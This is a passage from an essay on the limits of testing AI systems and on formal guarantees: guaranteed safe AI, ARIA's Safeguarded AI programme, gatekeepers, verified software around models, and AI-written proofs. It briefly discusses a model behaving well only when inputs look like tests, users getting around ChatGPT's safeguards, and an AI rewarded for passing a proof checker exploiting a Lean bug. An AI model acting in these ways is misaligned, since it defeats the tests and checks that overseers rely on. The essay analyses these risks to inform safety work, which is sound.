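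The limit on the rate of bad answers depends on the prompts and the grading. If the grader misses a quarter of the bad answers, the limit rises by a third. The limit is also an average, so at a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could produce 1,000 bad answers a day. Attackers keep looking for a prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can add known attacks to the distribution of prompts they sample from, but they cannot sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

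A model might also behave well only when its input looks like a test. No number of test prompts can rule this out if the model can tell them apart from real ones. Even without such behaviour, people tend to read too much into a clean record. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often, on average, would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without intervention. Being 95% confident that the rate is lower would take three million miles without intervention.

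### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers think testing is inadequate for very capable AI and want proofs instead. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. Their proposal does not require understanding the network. They reason that an AI system's computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so people could require a proof that each action is safe before allowing it, and even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem.

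Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The evidence can be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes accurate as computation increases. They concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The example supports using theory, but 0.4% is an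 observed failure rate, not a proof that any particular bridge will stand.

Critics focus on the world model because a proof concerns mathematical objects, and no complete set of equations describes a city street or a human body. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain internal faults but did not guarantee a safe landing. Software faults account for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave most of the risk.

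Proving that a new DNA sequence cannot harm anyone is harder still, because a verifier would have to predict its effects on the body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof about real-world AI might lose its relevance whenever physicists revised their theories.

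Supporters reply that useful guarantees can be much narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens does not require simulating the body. Similar proposals include chips that work only in a permitted location or stop after a set time. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also does not require an accurate world model. The model can be deliberately pessimistic, as long as it includes everything that could really happen.

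These replies answer only part of the criticism. A list of known pathogens does not cover a new one, and a pessimistic model can be so broad that the verifier can prove nothing, as happened in the first analysis of the braking car. The main disagreement is therefore about which dangers can be stated as a narrow property. Unauthorised access to a computer often can be, but persuading people to believe a falsehood cannot. Someone also has to establish that the machine in use is the one the proof describes.

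Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that allow an action only if it passes a formal check.

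The programme has since changed course. ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep dangerous AI from being openly available.

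Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The agency moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offers £2.5–3.5 million to each team that builds a security product, which AI will verify and a separate team will attack. The programme ends in late 2027. Its near-term goals now concern software, where the world model is much simpler, though this change of direction does not refute the original idea.

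### Proofs about the software around a model

A proof about software can protect people from some of a model's actions without analysing the model at all. Let y be any output the model might produce, and let S(y) be what the surrounding software does with it. Engineers then try to prove

∀y, S(y) is a permitted action

Software that checks a language model's actions could be proved to refuse, for example, to open any file outside one folder. The proof covers every possible model output, so it holds even if the model is badly trained, is hostile, or produces different text because of rounding. But it applies only to actions that pass through the software. It doesn't establish whether advice that the user is allowed to read is harmful.

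Verified software can withstand serious attacks. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C follow their specification for every input. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attacks by security testers, including in a helicopter with people on board. Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write.

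In October 2026 AI greatly reduced the work of formally verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests programs on large numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

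Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the typical proof length as 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

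The guarantee has limits similar to those of a neural network certificate. It covers the tested entry points but does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude failed to prove the property for some of the programs it attempted. The proofs also assume single-threaded programs, a fixed amount of memory, a model of Linux and RISC-V processors. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

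Leip presents a proof for a complete program on an x86 processor, where the same operation can be far more complicated than on RISC-V. A routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions on RISC-V and 316 in the x86 version the team verified. The proof assumes the exact processor type of the test machine, among other conditions. Software proofs therefore also depend on the execution environment, although the environment is easier to describe when the code uses whole numbers and runs its instructions in a fixed order.

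### What cheap proofs change

Easier proof-writing could remove some weaknesses of neural network verification. AI that can prove properties of 18,000 machine instructions could probably verify Murray's certifier, or the code that translates a network into a verifier's format. It might also prove error limits for the arithmetic of a particular GPU kernel. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean in 11 days.

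Any guarantee still depends on the program that checks the proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI system rewarded for passing the checker could learn to exploit such a bug. Checking important proofs with a second, independent program would reduce the risk.

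The specification is a harder problem, because a checker cannot verify that a theorem expresses what people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to translate a deliberately wrong step into a formal statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable. In another study the paper cites, an AI agent's formal statements passed the software's checks 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

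Claude's work on the libraries largely avoided this difficulty because existing tests supplied the property. "Does not crash" means much the same for every program. A proof that a language model's server never crashes would help its operator, but it would not cover the answers the server sends. AI can propose definitions of harm and look for cases those definitions miss, but people still have to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

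Making proofs easier to write does not reduce the number of cases to check in a large network. A program that reads a file usually repeats the same few instructions, so one argument about a single repetition can cover files of any length. A trained network has no comparable structure that a verifier can rely on. Even if each case needed only one line, a proof of 180 million lines could cover every combination of at most 27 undecided ReLUs.

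A much shorter proof may exist for a particular network, since the complexity theorems concern the worst case. Finding it would probably require an explanation like those Gross and colleagues used. AI could do much of the work of finding and testing such explanations. For a large language model, they would have to leave far less of the network unexplained than those for the small transformers did, or the errors would again make the guarantee useless.
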